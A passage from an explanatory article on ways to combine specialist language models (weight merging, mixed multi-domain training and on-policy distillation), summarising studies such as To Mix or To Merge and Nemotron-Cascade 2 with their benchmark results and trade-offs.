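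The researchers try to predict which merges will help by measuring KL divergence. For example, they have another domain's specialist answer coding prompts and measure how far its token probabilities are from those of the model that merges all five specialists. If the divergence is at most 0.02 more than the coding specialist's, they call the other specialist a neighbour in coding. The tool specialist meets this test and the mathematics specialist doesn't, which matches the merging results. But the researchers don't justify the 0.02 cutoff independently, and they say choosing it needs more work. The rule also fails for instruction following, where all four other specialists count as neighbours, yet merging any of them with the instruction specialist slightly lowered its IFBench score.

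The specialists' parameters help explain why merging works. In the layer that the researchers examined most closely, training changed about 30% of the parameters. For each pair of specialists, the overlap between the changed parameters was 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for random sets of that size. Where two specialists had changed the same parameters, the changes pointed in somewhat similar directions, especially among mathematics, coding and science, so adding the changes reinforced them more than it cancelled them.

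### What the averages leave out

Models with equal averages can solve different problems. On AIME 2025, the mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 problems, worse on 9 and equally well on 9. (The paper reports 16 and 11, which doesn't match its table.) The mixed model's success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another. A merged model's new skills resembled the specialists' more closely than a mixed or distilled model's did, so merging weights is the more predictable way to preserve what specialists have learned.

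The methods differ most in how well the resulting models judge their own reasoning. Mixed training cut the average score on this task from 83.3 to 58.1, but weight merging left it at 82.3 and on-policy distillation at 81.0. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer training specialists and combining them when self-checking matters.

Part of the mixed model's drop may come from the answer format. If a reply contained no readable verdict, the marking program counted it as a judgement that the reasoning was inadequate. On IFEval, the mixed model's answers were nearly always right, so this default would nearly always be wrong. Its score was lowest there, at 27.5. The researchers used only one prompt, so retesting with another would show how much of the loss is real.

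### Repairing losses in Nemotron-Cascade 2

NVIDIA used on-policy distillation to repair a model partway through a long sequence of RL stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Its predecessor had lost little from one stage to the next, but the new model trained on more kinds of tasks and its scores fluctuated noticeably. RLVR often made its answers less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could lower its mathematics scores. Training on instruction following could lower its chat scores.

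After SFT, the researchers trained the model on instruction following and then on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. Next came distillation, then RLHF, then training on long documents, contest programming and software engineering. In the previous model, RLHF came before instruction following. The researchers reversed the order because the new RLHF stage hardly affected instruction following, while training on instructions still harmed chat. They conclude that no single order is best for every model.

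The distillation stage used three teachers, all descended from the same SFT model:

- For mathematics, the teacher was the SFT model itself, which was already strong in that domain.
- For chat, it was a copy of the SFT model that had gone straight to RLHF.
- For the remaining tasks, it was a version saved during the RL stages just completed.

Using the SFT model as a teacher lets the student relearn mathematics from an earlier version of itself. Blending the student with an earlier version has the same purpose, but distillation can limit the earlier version's influence to mathematics prompts.

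The researchers compared distillation with RLHF on ArenaHard v2, a newer version of the chat test used for the previous model:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation did as well as RLHF or better in a third of the steps. But the teacher model for chat had already gone through RLHF, and the comparison doesn't count the teacher's training. Distillation quickly transfers a skill that some version of the model already has, whereas RLHF has to develop it.

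The evidence for mathematics is weaker. When training used only mathematics prompts, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while RL reached 91.0 after 25 steps. Distillation's gain amounts to less than one problem on the exam, and a run with one teacher doesn't show whether the student would recover as much of each teacher's performance when learning from three at once.

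Zhao and colleagues, who had compared fresh answers with saved ones, found a larger gain with the same student and mathematics teacher. The student's average over four competitions rose from 67.1 to 74.1, close to the teacher's 74.4. Most of the team also work at NVIDIA.

### Other recent models

Several other developers now use the same method. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models that were trained with it to combine a broad range of abilities. GLM-5's developers used it between training stages to recover declining skills, as NVIDIA did, and Baichuan-M3's developers used it for a specialised medical model.

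According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of two earlier models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, trained on several domains together, while those of a third, GLM-4.5, trained specialists and combined them. The paper suggests that developers favour distillation, even though its advantage over weight merging is small, because they can adjust each teacher's influence during training.

### When distillation falls short

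Distillation requires prompts that cover the skills a developer wants to restore. Chen and colleagues tested the case where a specialist's developer doesn't have the original model's training data. They used SFT to turn a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model into a role-play specialist, which lowered its average on nine general scores from 53.4 to 30.9. They then distilled from the original model on 10,000 public prompts and from the specialist on 10,000 role-play prompts.

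This raised the general average only to 43.8, recovering 57% of the loss. Skills recovered unevenly. The score on logic puzzles rose from 31.5 to 71.3, close to the original 79.5, but creative writing reached only 13.7, compared with 65.8 originally. In a second experiment with a medical specialist, the IFEval score had fallen from 84.7 to 49.0, and distillation left it at 48.1.

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for restoring general skills and preserving role-play mostly conflicted, so averaging them in one update cancelled part of the progress. Many prompts also produced only small differences between teacher and student, which weakened the effect of the more useful prompts. They therefore alternate three updates on general prompts with one on role-play, and train mainly on the prompts where teacher and student differ most. This raised the general average to 49.1, and the model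 also did better at role-play than the specialist. Their main comparison doesn't include blending the specialist's parameters with the original model's, which would have required no prompts.

Distillation can also fail when the teacher and student are too different. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity as the share of their 64 most probable next tokens that the two models have in common, averaged across the student's answers. This overlap was 89% for the Nemotron pair, and training on fresh answers worked as well as training on answers saved from the original student. The overlap was 62.5% for a small Qwen student and a larger Qwen teacher. That student's score on the four competitions rose from 9.0 to 26.2 with fresh answers, but to 39.8 with saved ones.

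Their explanation is that a student unlike its teacher writes longer and stranger answers as training goes on. The teacher then scores text it would never have written, so its probabilities are a poor guide. Specialists that share a recent starting model should mostly avoid this problem. Even for the Nemotron pair, though, training on fresh answers took 4.5 times as long and did not improve results in mathematics.

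### Which route makes sense?

For a developer starting from scratch with limited compute, mixed training is the best-supported choice. *To Mix or To Merge* recommends specialists when performance in a single domain matters most, but its scores support this mainly for coding. The coding specialist beat the mixed model by about 2 points on both versions of LiveCodeBench, while the mixed model beat the relevant specialist on both AIME exams, both instruction tests and tool use. The study used one 4-billion-parameter model that had already had broad SFT, so mixing may hurt performance more in other models.

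Specialists make more sense when the domains need very different training. Yang and colleagues point out that separate stages let them choose settings for each domain and avoid making quick tasks wait for slow ones. In their coding stage, checking the 2,048 programs from one training step took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Developers can also train specialists at the same time and improve one without retraining the rest.

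If suitable specialists already exist and share a starting model, merging their weights is worth trying first because it takes only arithmetic and a round of testing. If the merged model loses too much in one domain, as happened with coding, distillation is a reasonable next step, provided the developer has good prompts for every skill that matters. When a single model has lost general ability during fine-tuning, the easiest remedy is to blend it with its earlier version, although this usually loses some of the new skill.
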